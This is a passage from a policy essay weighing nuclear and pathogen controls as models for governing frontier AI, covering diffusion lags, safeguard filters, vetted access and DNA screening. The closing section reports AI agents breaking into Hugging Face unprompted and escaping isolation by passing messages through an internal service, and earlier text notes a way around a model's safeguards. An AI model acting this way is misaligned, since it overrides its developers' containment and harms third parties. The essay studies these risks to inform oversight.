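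Open releases spread each capability within months, but they do not end this kind of concentration, because a few companies always have a newer one. Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3 spread the spring's capabilities, but the first people to train and test a more capable model were still at the leading companies. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 213 days in the early scaling era. If open models are four to seven months behind, then at any given time they have yet to match the last two to four of these releases.

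The nuclear comparison holds here in an altered form. There would still be only a few sites to inspect at any time, but the sites and the models would change. An inspector can watch the same enriched uranium for decades, while an inspector of frontier AI would have to watch whichever companies were ahead and examine a different model every couple of months.

The argument has limits. Some dangers of the newest models arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to escape from an ordinary test environment. These dangers appear first at the leading companies, but other developers will reach the same level a few months later, perhaps with weaker security. Concentration also lasts only as long as the leaders advance faster than others can copy them. Their larger budgets have allowed this so far, but that may not continue.

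### Can a few months support a control regime?

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between the frontier and what the public can use is "at most a few months, not years". If nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities only that long, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare society for when they are widely available. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models, and would probably end up licensing releases. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to specify where they would stop. Without a limit, they expect demands for government power to grow as models improve.

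The measurements mostly support them on misuse. Some lags are longer than "a few months" suggests, but even ten months is very short compared with the decades governments spent building the nuclear regime. If a country had begun negotiating a treaty about Mythos Preview in April, it would have had little left to protect by September.

Supervising the newest models needs less time. A standing body would have to finish its work on each model before that model could do harm, and could then move on to the next. Z.ai gave itself two weeks to assess GLM-5.3, though an outside inspector starting from nothing might well need longer. Kapoor and Narayanan call voluntary evaluation before release a fairly mild measure, and say it could give defenders more time if governments do it well. A check before release would still come too late for a hazard like the Hugging Face break-in, so a body concerned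 with loss of control would also have to examine training and internal testing.

Their objection about power is harder to answer. They warn that controls on each new technology could permanently expand government power over publishing and research. If every advance again concentrates capability in a few developers, the case for supervision is renewed each time, and supervision has no end date. Limiting it to the few developers at the frontier would be less intrusive than regulating everybody who downloads a model. But somebody would have to decide each year which developers belong in that group, and the companies already in it would have a stake in the decision.

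### What would lengthen the period, and what would end it

Leading companies could lengthen the lag by withholding their models. A competitor cannot distil a model it cannot query, and it has less information for working out how the leader made the advance. Cloutier and colleagues describe this reverse engineering as a regular part of the cycle, after which other companies build the same advance into their own models. However, a company that withholds a model may still use it heavily for its own research. Withholding the model would protect the public from criminal misuse for longer, but the hazards of internal use would remain and be harder for outsiders to see.

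Open developers could also delay their releases. Axios reports that during the two-week delay Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. A longer delay would give defenders more time, but only if other open developers did the same, because users need just one good set of weights. Chip controls may also help by making training slower and more expensive for followers.

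The period in which only a few developers have a capability could end abruptly if a leading company published the weights of its best model, or if someone stole them and posted them online. Kapoor and Narayanan worry instead about a technical breakthrough that makes models much cheaper to train, and they warn that the damage would be worse if society had relied on nonproliferation and neglected its defences. If such a method became public, many more developers could reach today's frontier, though the leaders might still be first to develop the next capability.

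If only the leaders halted, the gap would close more slowly. If closed frontier models stopped improving and open models kept gaining 14 points a year, the open models would make up an eight-point deficit in about seven months. They would probably need longer, because they would have no newer models to learn from. A company that paused for safety reasons could therefore count on some months before others reached the same point.

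Faster research would widen the gap in capability even if the lag in months stayed the same. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of just under five points. If AI systems doubled the pace of research for everyone, the same lag would be a gap of more than nine. Open models could even catch up sooner on every known capability while frontier companies moved further ahead of what anyone outside had been able to test.

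## Do AI's broad civilian benefits break the nuclear comparison?

Any rule for the few companies at the frontier also affects their customers. More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them for ordinary tasks such as writing software, translating a letter or checking a contract. Horowitz and Kahn give this broad civilian use as their first reason to reject the nuclear comparison. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology has affected world politics mainly through weapons. AI has uses in almost every industry, and they expect even armed forces to use it mostly for work such as decision support. Restricting uranium enrichment limits one of several ways to generate electricity, while restricting AI as tightly would hold back drug research, accounting and school lessons.

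Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is only one of several things that can make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Training more physicists does too, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. But a doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, who may refuse to help a terrorist, whereas someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share the method with thousands of people the same day.

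In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed the whole economy, than to a bomb, which "does one thing". The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow the use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel was replying to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that the United States would have every reason to destroy a private maker of nuclear weapons that dictated terms to the military. By that logic, Patel said, a government could have requisitioned any factory during the industrial revolution. Industrialisation also produced bombers and poison gas, which Patel says societies dealt with by banning or regulating the particular weapons. He wants similar laws for AI, against destructive acts such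 as cyberattacks and government abuses such as mass surveillance.

Patel was mainly arguing against state command of AI companies, and the comparison supports that argument well. It is less useful against inspection, because his own list of industrial weapons includes nuclear weapons. Governments controlled nuclear material, inspected the plants and sometimes bombed them, which went far beyond banning the weapons' use.

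### All or nothing, or by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn slightly oversimplify the nuclear side when they contrast the bomb's all-or-nothing strategic value with AI's gradual value. Robichaud counts two dozen countries that keep some nuclear latency, meaning they could build a bomb but have not. A state can even meet its treaty obligations while being "a screw's turn" from an assembled weapon.

An AI's general ability may grow smoothly while the danger of a particular attack rises steeply. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps in a row, like the simulated break-in that Britain's AI Security Institute uses, and a model succeeds at each step with probability q. It completes the attack with probability q³², which is about 3% if q is 0.90, 19% if q is 0.95 and 72% if q is 0.99. Retrying failed steps would make the rise less steep, and real steps differ in difficulty, but a model that became only a tenth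 better at each step could still go from rarely completing the attack to usually completing it.

Gradual value makes a treaty harder to write, because governments would have to choose where to limit AI, and each would prefer a limit that restricted its rivals more than itself.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied equipment and information to schools, hospitals and research institutes around the world. The programme had real benefits, but Robichaud writes that nuclear trade, and Atoms for Peace in particular, sped up the spread of plants that could make bomb fuel. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

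The Non-Proliferation Treaty made civilian benefits part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though without a deadline. The treaty did not ban countries from enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, as long as they let inspectors in.

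The civilian benefits of nuclear technology helped make control possible because they gave suppliers something to offer in exchange for inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that borrows this idea. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. The offer would be less attractive to a state that could download a nearly equal model for free. Hatz also notes a complaint familiar from the nuclear regime, that a club of advanced states may entrench the gap between its members and everyone else.

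Hatz finds that scholars often use the nuclear case without assuming that AI is very similar to nuclear technology. They draw concepts from nuclear history, learn from its failed policies and use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz argues that critics who list differences overlook these uses. These uses are a good reason to study nuclear history, but they don't show that nuclear-style controls would work for AI.

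### Telling peaceful use from dangerous use

Uranium for power stations usually contains 3–5% uranium-235, while uranium for weapons contains about 90%. An inspector with the right instruments can measure the difference. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel is also a separate step that power stations don't need. These differences partly distinguish civilian from military use, but the same centrifuges can make both grades of uranium, and uranium at 4% has already had about two thirds of the separation work that 90% requires.

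In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe rate military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They quote an American intelligence estimate from 1963 that the plutonium route to a bomb was at first "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In their view, states accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear technology had few other uses, so a visit revealed little about the rest of the country. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but mentioned no risk beyond that industry.

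Vaynman and Volpe tested this explanation on 24 military technologies, some in more than one period. They asked how easily states could tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy used each technology.

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
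| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited or no inspections | Drones since 2006 and cyber weapons: no agreements |

They expect AI to belong in the bottom right-hand corner, which they call a "dead zone". Inspectors would need to see an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it was military or civilian, and what they learned might expose many other military and commercial systems. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly calls AI's military and civilian uses "inseparable" and those of nuclear technology partly separable, because outsiders can observe some enrichment. AI's generality therefore weakens the control claim, mostly because inspecting a technology that a country uses everywhere would reveal too many of its secrets.

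The evidence does not support a confident prediction that this will doom international controls on military AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, so none of their cases closely resembles AI. They also rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same, as having few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification. The chemical industry serves much of the world economy, so a wide range of civilian uses does not by itself rule out inspections. The problem of secrecy also arises mainly between rivals, since an American inspector can visit an American AI company without having to show China what is there.

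Civilian and military uses can also become easier to tell apart. Talks on limiting missiles failed in the 1960s partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and sites to launch satellites and test missiles. By the early 1970s, its space rockets had grown larger and its missiles were in underground silos, so American satellites could distinguish the two and the United States stopped demanding inspections. AI developers could deliberately try to create a similar difference between civilian and military systems.

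### Separating the uses of one set of weights

Separating civilian from dangerous uses is harder for AI than for nuclear technology, because the same weights that write software can also find its flaws. A programmer who repairs a security hole has to understand how an attacker would get in. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that a coding score rose from 32.4% to 49.1% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while a hacking score rose from 61.7% to 76.3%. Anthropic may have trained for both, but general progress in programming would tend to raise both scores.

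One approach is to block requests by subject. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with filters that passed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the filters took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average but sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the cyber filters lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, by affecting tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The drop was smaller on a benchmark of scientific work, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the version with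 fewer safeguards scored 75.3%.

Filters can also fail by letting harmful requests through. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a way round Fable 5's safeguards prompted the US export controls of June 2026. The models returned with a new filter that stops this technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed. Anthropic therefore needs to monitor users as well as filter their requests, so that it can suspend an account well before the hundredth attempt. The basic weakness of a filter is that it checks a request without information about its purpose, and a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may ask the same question about the same program.

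Vetted access addresses this by checking the person. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives defenders abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. But a vetted employee can misuse an account or lose control of it, and legitimate researchers without the right credentials may not get access. Developers also face commercial pressure to widen access. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) points out that Anthropic began selling a public version of this class of model less than three months after restricting it to a handful of organisations. Better safeguards may have justified the change, but outsiders would find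 that hard to judge.

Filters on requests and checks on users both depend on the company keeping the weights secure. A thief who took low-enriched fuel from a power station would still have to enrich it further to make a bomb, but one who took the weights of Fable 5.2 would in effect have Mythos 5.2, because the filters that separate the two products run on Anthropic's servers.

Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data could make the weights themselves less dangerous. If a developer left out papers on making viruses more transmissible, neither the model nor any copy of its weights would contain that knowledge. However, someone with a copy could train the missing material back in or give the model the papers to read. Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for general skills. A developer can leave out a few thousand virology papers, but a model that had never seen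 ordinary code, with its errors and fixes, would be a poor programmer. Even leaving out the virology papers would hamper vaccine researchers who use the model.

AI's civilian uses can therefore be separated from its dangerous ones to some extent, especially in biology, but most of that separation comes from rules about which users may ask which questions. The separation is weakest for hacking, because it is so close to ordinary programming. Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of the separation in every field.

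### Electricity and industrialisation

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet mainly to explain why adoption is slow. Much of what a firm knows, for instance, is not written down for a model to learn. Safety requirements slow adoption further. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each stage of testing safe before attempting a larger one. The comparison explains why a capable model may take years to change a hospital or a factory. It also explains why a broad restriction would hold back many benefits, since it would delay thousands of uses that nobody has worked out yet.

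The electricity analogy is much less informative about a single actor who wants to cause mass harm. A factory owner who bought a dynamo in 1900 could not use it to stop the machines in other people's factories. Electricity caused fires and electrocutions, but mostly near the person using it, whereas someone with a capable model can attack computers on another continent.

Attackers also need reliability less than civilian users do. Few people would buy a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred, but a criminal might be happy with a tool that broke into one network in a hundred, if attempts took little money or effort and failures had few consequences. The unreliability that holds back civilian products is therefore less of a barrier to misuse.

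The comparison with industrialisation allows for new weapons, but Patel's preferred laws would mostly punish people after they had used such weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest something similar for states, which could agree to limit behaviour rather than capabilities. They concede that governments could then respond only once the damage was done. Responding afterwards is acceptable for fraud, where courts can punish the offender and sometimes return the money, but much less so for an attack that kills thousands of people or that nobody can trace.

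Patel's argument also relies on competition. He agrees that a private company should not control AI if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, but he expects many companies to have such abilities. That would make it harder for one company to dominate, but it would also give more people the means to do harm.

### Benefits and the price of control

Suppose a control removes a share r of the expected harm H and sacrifices a share s of the benefits B. If other costs are small, the control is worthwhile when

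rH > sB

AI's generality makes its total civilian benefits, B, very large. Shutting down every model would sacrifice all of them (s = 1), and only an enormous reduction in harm could justify that. A test before release, or a filter that interrupts a few sessions in a hundred, has a much smaller s. For the same reduction in harm, a control that sacrifices 1% of the benefits can be worthwhile even when B is a hundred times larger than the level at which a ban would be justified. Governments therefore have to be more precise with AI than with uranium enrichment, where they could use clumsy controls because B was modest.

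AI's civilian benefits don't reduce its potential harms, except where those benefits include better defences. If an AI-designed pathogen could kill millions of people, AI's benefits in education wouldn't lower the death toll. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", and on that basis AI's civilian benefits don't undermine the comparison.

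Some of the harms of regulation are political and hard to quantify. Patel fears that a regulator with power over "catastrophic risk" or "threats to national security" could use those vague terms against a company whose model criticised the government or refused to help with surveillance. His fear is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and it is a reason to prefer narrow rules that name specific AI capabilities.

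Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy the regulators of other widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Medicines benefit almost everyone, yet a company generally may not sell a new one in the United States until the agency has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Most people accept that a drug can be dangerous even though medicine is valuable. They argue about how long the review should take and how many patients suffer while waiting for approval.

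## Do the same objections apply to dangerous pathogens?

Vaccines and many other medicines come from research on the organisms that cause disease, so governments have long had to control dangerous biological work without losing its benefits. Pathogens are a useful test of the objections to the nuclear comparison because most of those objections are true of pathogens too. Microbiology has no chokepoint, is easy to copy, keeps getting cheaper and does a great deal of good, but none of this makes it harmless or uncontrollable.

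### The four objections in biology

Weapons-grade uranium does not occur in nature, but many dangerous pathogens already exist in wild animals, livestock and people, and no inspector could account for them all. The smallpox virus is the main exception. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have permission to keep the virus. But scarcity protects less than it used to, because scientists can now build some viruses from their genetic sequence, as they did with poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says the poliovirus work prompted private organisations to start working against misuse.

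Biology has a partial chokepoint in the companies that make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) calls synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. Checking orders can stop someone who needs DNA from a supplier but not someone who already has the organism, just as controls on training clusters can't stop someone who already has a model's weights.

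Pathogens are even easier to copy than AI models, since they reproduce by themselves in a suitable host. American laboratories that hold listed high-risk agents must keep an accurate inventory and audit it when, for example, a lead researcher leaves. These records are useful, but they can't give as much assurance as weighing plutonium does, because a tiny sample can grow into a new stock. Made-to-order DNA poses the same problem. Carlson (2022), who has tracked the industry since 2000, points out that one copy is in principle enough to produce billions of objects, so a customer who has the final sequence needs no more synthesis. A supplier may therefore get only one chance to notice a dangerous order.

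The price of DNA has also fallen steeply. In Carlson's figures, a synthetic gene cost $4 per base (one letter of the genetic code) in 2003, $1 in 2006, 35 cents in 2010 and 2 cents in 2017. The price fell 200-fold in 14 years, halving about every 22 months. At that rate, a cost of $1 billion would take about 18 years to fall to $1 million, compared with a little over three years in the earlier example of AI training.

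The decline may have stopped. *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages* lists four sellers whose advertised prices in August 2026 ranged from 7 to 15 cents per base pair, with a median of 11. List prices can be higher than what large customers pay, and the products differ, so this doesn't prove that DNA has become more expensive. But Carlson had warned that prices might not keep falling, because many suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt. Short fragments are much cheaper than whole genes. Carlson's later update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), gives a range of 0.001 to 0.1 cents per base for fragments made in very small volumes on arrays, although he finds these prices hard to pin down.

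Biology has at least as strong a claim to civilian benefits as AI does. Modified microbes make most of the world's insulin, and vaccine designers need to know how viruses infect people and evade immunity. The same knowledge could help somebody make a virus more dangerous, so beneficial and harmful uses are hard to separate in biology too.

### What this does to the nuclear comparison

All four features weaken the nuclear comparison much more than the biological one. Nuclear controls rely on a scarce material, for which chips are an imperfect substitute. Biological controls have never relied on a scarce material, so the lack of one in AI is not a reason to reject biological controls as a model.

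The objections also have no bearing on how much harm a pathogen could do. An infection that starts in one place can kill millions of people in countries that do no biological research, however cheap DNA becomes. The objections have no bearing on how much harm AI could do either, but showing that AI is as dangerous as a pandemic would take evidence about what models can do.

Governments respond to biological risks with several incomplete measures. They restrict access to some agents, require containment for certain work and, increasingly, want suppliers to screen DNA orders. They also pay for vaccines and disease surveillance, because some outbreaks will start despite these rules. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats screening and laboratory regulation as one part of prevention and has separate chapters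 on detection, attribution, response and resilience.

Advocates of open models can also find support here. Most microbiology is open. Researchers publish their methods and share ordinary organisms, and the strictest rules cover only a small part of the field. Unlike a policy that treated every advanced chip like enriched uranium, an AI policy that copied this approach would leave most models alone and impose heavy restrictions only where there was a specific reason to fear mass harm.

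### Where pathogens and models differ

A genome sequence is a file, as a model's weights are, but it does nothing until a skilled person turns it into an organism. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack depends on materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, meaning skill that people gain by practice and can't easily write down. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed to kill anyone with them. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs chips to run it, but much less skill of their own, because the model can do part of the work. (How far AI can supply a novice's missing laboratory skills is disputed.)

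A biological attack requires skill and materials, which gives governments more places to intervene. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Cyberattacks offer fewer places to intervene, since the attacker may never handle anything physical.

Once released, a contagious pathogen is harder to stop than a model. A model runs only on chips that somebody owns, powers and could in principle turn off, whereas a virus needs only people or animals to infect. But a virus can spread no faster than its hosts meet or travel, while a cyberattack can cross the world within minutes.

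AI models are easier to examine than pathogens. A tester can run many identical copies of a model, give them thousands of tasks and record every step of the calculation. People can't learn much from reading the weights, but the tests are quick and repeatable. A biologist can read a virus's genome but can't reliably tell from it how the virus would behave in people. Learning more requires experiments on cells or animals in a containment laboratory, and some of those experiments carry risks.

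Biologists usually know roughly what they are dealing with before they start. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, lists a risk assessment before any project begins as the first component of American practice. It also notes exceptions, including newly discovered agents and apparently harmless ones that evolve or are modified. AI developers, by contrast, routinely discover abilities only after training.

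### Laboratories and the people inside them

Maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories are still rare. In February 2026, GAO found them in 19 countries and Taiwan, and four more countries were planning or building one. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) reports that the number of these laboratories in operation, under construction or planned rose from 59 in 23 countries in 2021 to 69 in 27 countries in 2023. About three quarters of those in operation were in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023).

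Far less is known about BSL-3 laboratories, the next level down. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* found no comprehensive list of them and had to use scientific papers to look for them. AI inspectors would have the same trouble finding smaller clusters that could still run a dangerous model.

The rules for these laboratories vary a good deal between countries. GAO compared the published guidance of ten other G20 members with ten components of American practice. Canada's matched on all ten. GAO found nothing comparable in Japan's guidance for biological agents in general, although Japan has guidelines for high-risk agents. GAO did not check whether anyone enforced the rules, so a close match may be weak evidence of safety. King's College London judged the management of research that could be misused to be the weakest part of national oversight.

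In the United States, the main biosafety manual is advisory. Binding rules apply to listed high-risk agents, whose users must register, pass a government security check and allow unannounced inspections. Laboratories outside these systems can go unnoticed. In 2022 a city code-enforcement officer discovered an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, storing unidentified biological materials. The National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's biosafety rules, which now cover work with engineered genetic material, to all biological hazards. These rules would still be conditions of public funding, so they might not have covered a laboratory like the one in Reedley.

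Even strict containment has failed. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, above a laboratory that was studying the virus. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. Vetting and locked doors are of limited use against people authorised to be inside, and AI companies have the same problem with employees who can access the model weights.

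International control has a worse record. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The outside world learned its size mainly from defectors. The treaty had no means of verification and there were no centrifuge halls to photograph, so other governments could suspect a breach but not prove it. This is the strongest reason in the biological comparison to doubt that rival states will limit AI by agreement.

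### Screening DNA orders

Screening means comparing an order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. Epstein and colleagues describe the American system as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. In the mid-2000s, private organisations developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use, and screening has been voluntary for most of the time since.

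On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. A federal standards agency will test the screening systems, whereas the government previously relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

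The screening policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and can charge less than competitors that do. Suppliers that also sell to buyers the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to private buyers. A future president could also revise the policy, and the standards agency's work depends on funding.

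The industry mostly wants such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June 2026 whose signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A universal rule would help the manufacturers by removing the advantage of competitors that skip screening. The AI companies also have an interest in the law, because screening puts a safeguard, and its cost, outside their models. That interest is no reason to reject the law, but the companies' support for controls on DNA is little evidence of which controls they would accept on AI.

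Foreign suppliers are another possible gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because companies abroad would have to comply to sell in the United States. This might work for DNA, which suppliers have to ship to customers, but it would work less well for open-weight models, which developers can post online without selling anything to Americans.

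DNA suppliers' screening is still far from the goals Monrad and colleagues set for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They don't expect to cover every supplier, and they also want legitimate researchers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Partial coverage can still help if attackers can't tell which suppliers are lax, and keeping attackers uncertain about this is another of their goals. A single good set of published model weights is different, because anyone can see that it is available.

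### The American rules on high-risk research

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis also kills more than a million people a year, so delaying useful research on it could lead to more deaths.

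The permanent rules followed in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making an agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. An independent body reviews unclear cases, ideally within 90 days. Researchers must also stop and report within 24 hours if their work unexpectedly falls under the ban.

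*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new one is based on the possible consequences of the research. A test of consequences can cover new hazards that a list would miss, but researchers can't tell as easily what falls under it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, called it an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objected, and one of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work.

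AI regulators face the same choice between naming particular abilities and using a broad phrase such as "catastrophic risk". The dispute over tuberculosis suggests that a broad phrase will stop some work that hardly anyone considers dangerous, at least until reviewers have decided enough cases for researchers to know what to expect.

The research policy does not ban privately funded work either, although it asks officials to look into covering it. It also does not cover purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply when somebody proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. Intervening then is sensible as long as making the organism is hard, but the ban still does not cover privately funded laboratories.

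Nobody can say how many disasters these controls have prevented. No one is known to have started a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, but that may be as much because the work is difficult and few people want to do it as because of the rules. Accidents are also hard to count, and scientists and governments still disagree about whether covid-19 began in a laboratory. The biological record supports using several imperfect controls together more than it supports relying heavily on any one of them.

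### Nuclear material, pathogens and frontier models

| Feature | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA, for some routes only | Chips, mainly for training |
| Copying | None; each kilogram takes new work | Organisms reproduce themselves | Anyone with the weights can copy them in minutes |
| Cost | Export controls and inspections raised it | Gene synthesis fell 200-fold from 2003 to 2017, then may have levelled off | Training for a given ability gets several times cheaper each year |
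| Civilian benefits | Modest, partly separable | Very broad, hard to separate | Very broad, hard to separate |
| Most advanced sites | Nine states have weapons | BSL-4 laboratories in 19 countries and Taiwan | A handful of companies |
| Also needed to do harm | A weapon and a way to deliver it | Laboratory skill and equipment | Enough chips to run the model |
| Recall after release | Possible if someone recovers the material | Impossible once an agent spreads widely | Possible for closed models only |
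| Hazard known before work starts | Yes | Mostly | Often only after training |

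## Does AI differ from uranium and viruses because it can pursue goals?

Most critics of the nuclear comparison say that it exaggerates the danger of AI or how easily governments could control it. Others say that comparing AI to uranium and viruses understates the danger. Unlike plutonium or a virus, an AI system working towards a goal may look for ways around the barriers meant to contain it, as several did in 2026.

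### Passive, self-propagating and goal-directed hazards

A passive hazard stays where people put it. Plutonium can leak or burn, but wind, water or a thief has to carry it anywhere.

A self-propagating hazard such as a virus can make more of itself without having a goal. Natural selection can produce a strain that evades a vaccine, but only through random mutations in a great many viruses. Computer worms, which have existed for decades, copy themselves from one machine to the next, but an ordinary worm follows fixed instructions and can't spread where those instructions don't work.

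A goal-directed hazard selects actions by how well they serve a goal, and selects different ones when circumstances change. This doesn't require consciousness or desires. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it finds another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first. The goal can be harmless in itself. In the incidents of 2026, people assigned the models' tasks, and the trouble came from how the models carried them out.

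A file of model weights on a disk is as passive as plutonium. Once someone runs the model as an agent, with tools and permission to take many steps unsupervised, it can pursue goals. If it also copied its weights to other machines, it would be self-propagating. The comparison with nuclear material therefore suits the theft of weights much better than it suits a running agent.

Nuclear security staff already deal with opponents who pursue goals: thieves, spies and disloyal employees. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will break, because it is no more likely to break when its backup is out for repair. A guard has to assume that a thief will strike when a backup is out. Unlike uranium, an AI agent may itself choose when to act, so its developer has to plan for deliberate attempts to exploit weak safeguards as well as for random failures.

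### Why barriers can fail together

Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the internet, and each fails once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single cause defeats all three once in a thousand attempts, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. Making one barrier ten times stronger would then hardly reduce the risk, unless the change also removed the shared cause.

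When a single event disables several safety barriers, nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Engineers can look for such causes by asking what a flood or a fire would reach. It is harder to list what a capable agent might try, and an agent that tries many routes is likely to find any weakness that the barriers share.

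OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed them to target the company, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test the full extent of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that they left messages in an internal service that supplied software components, and reached the internet through the same service.

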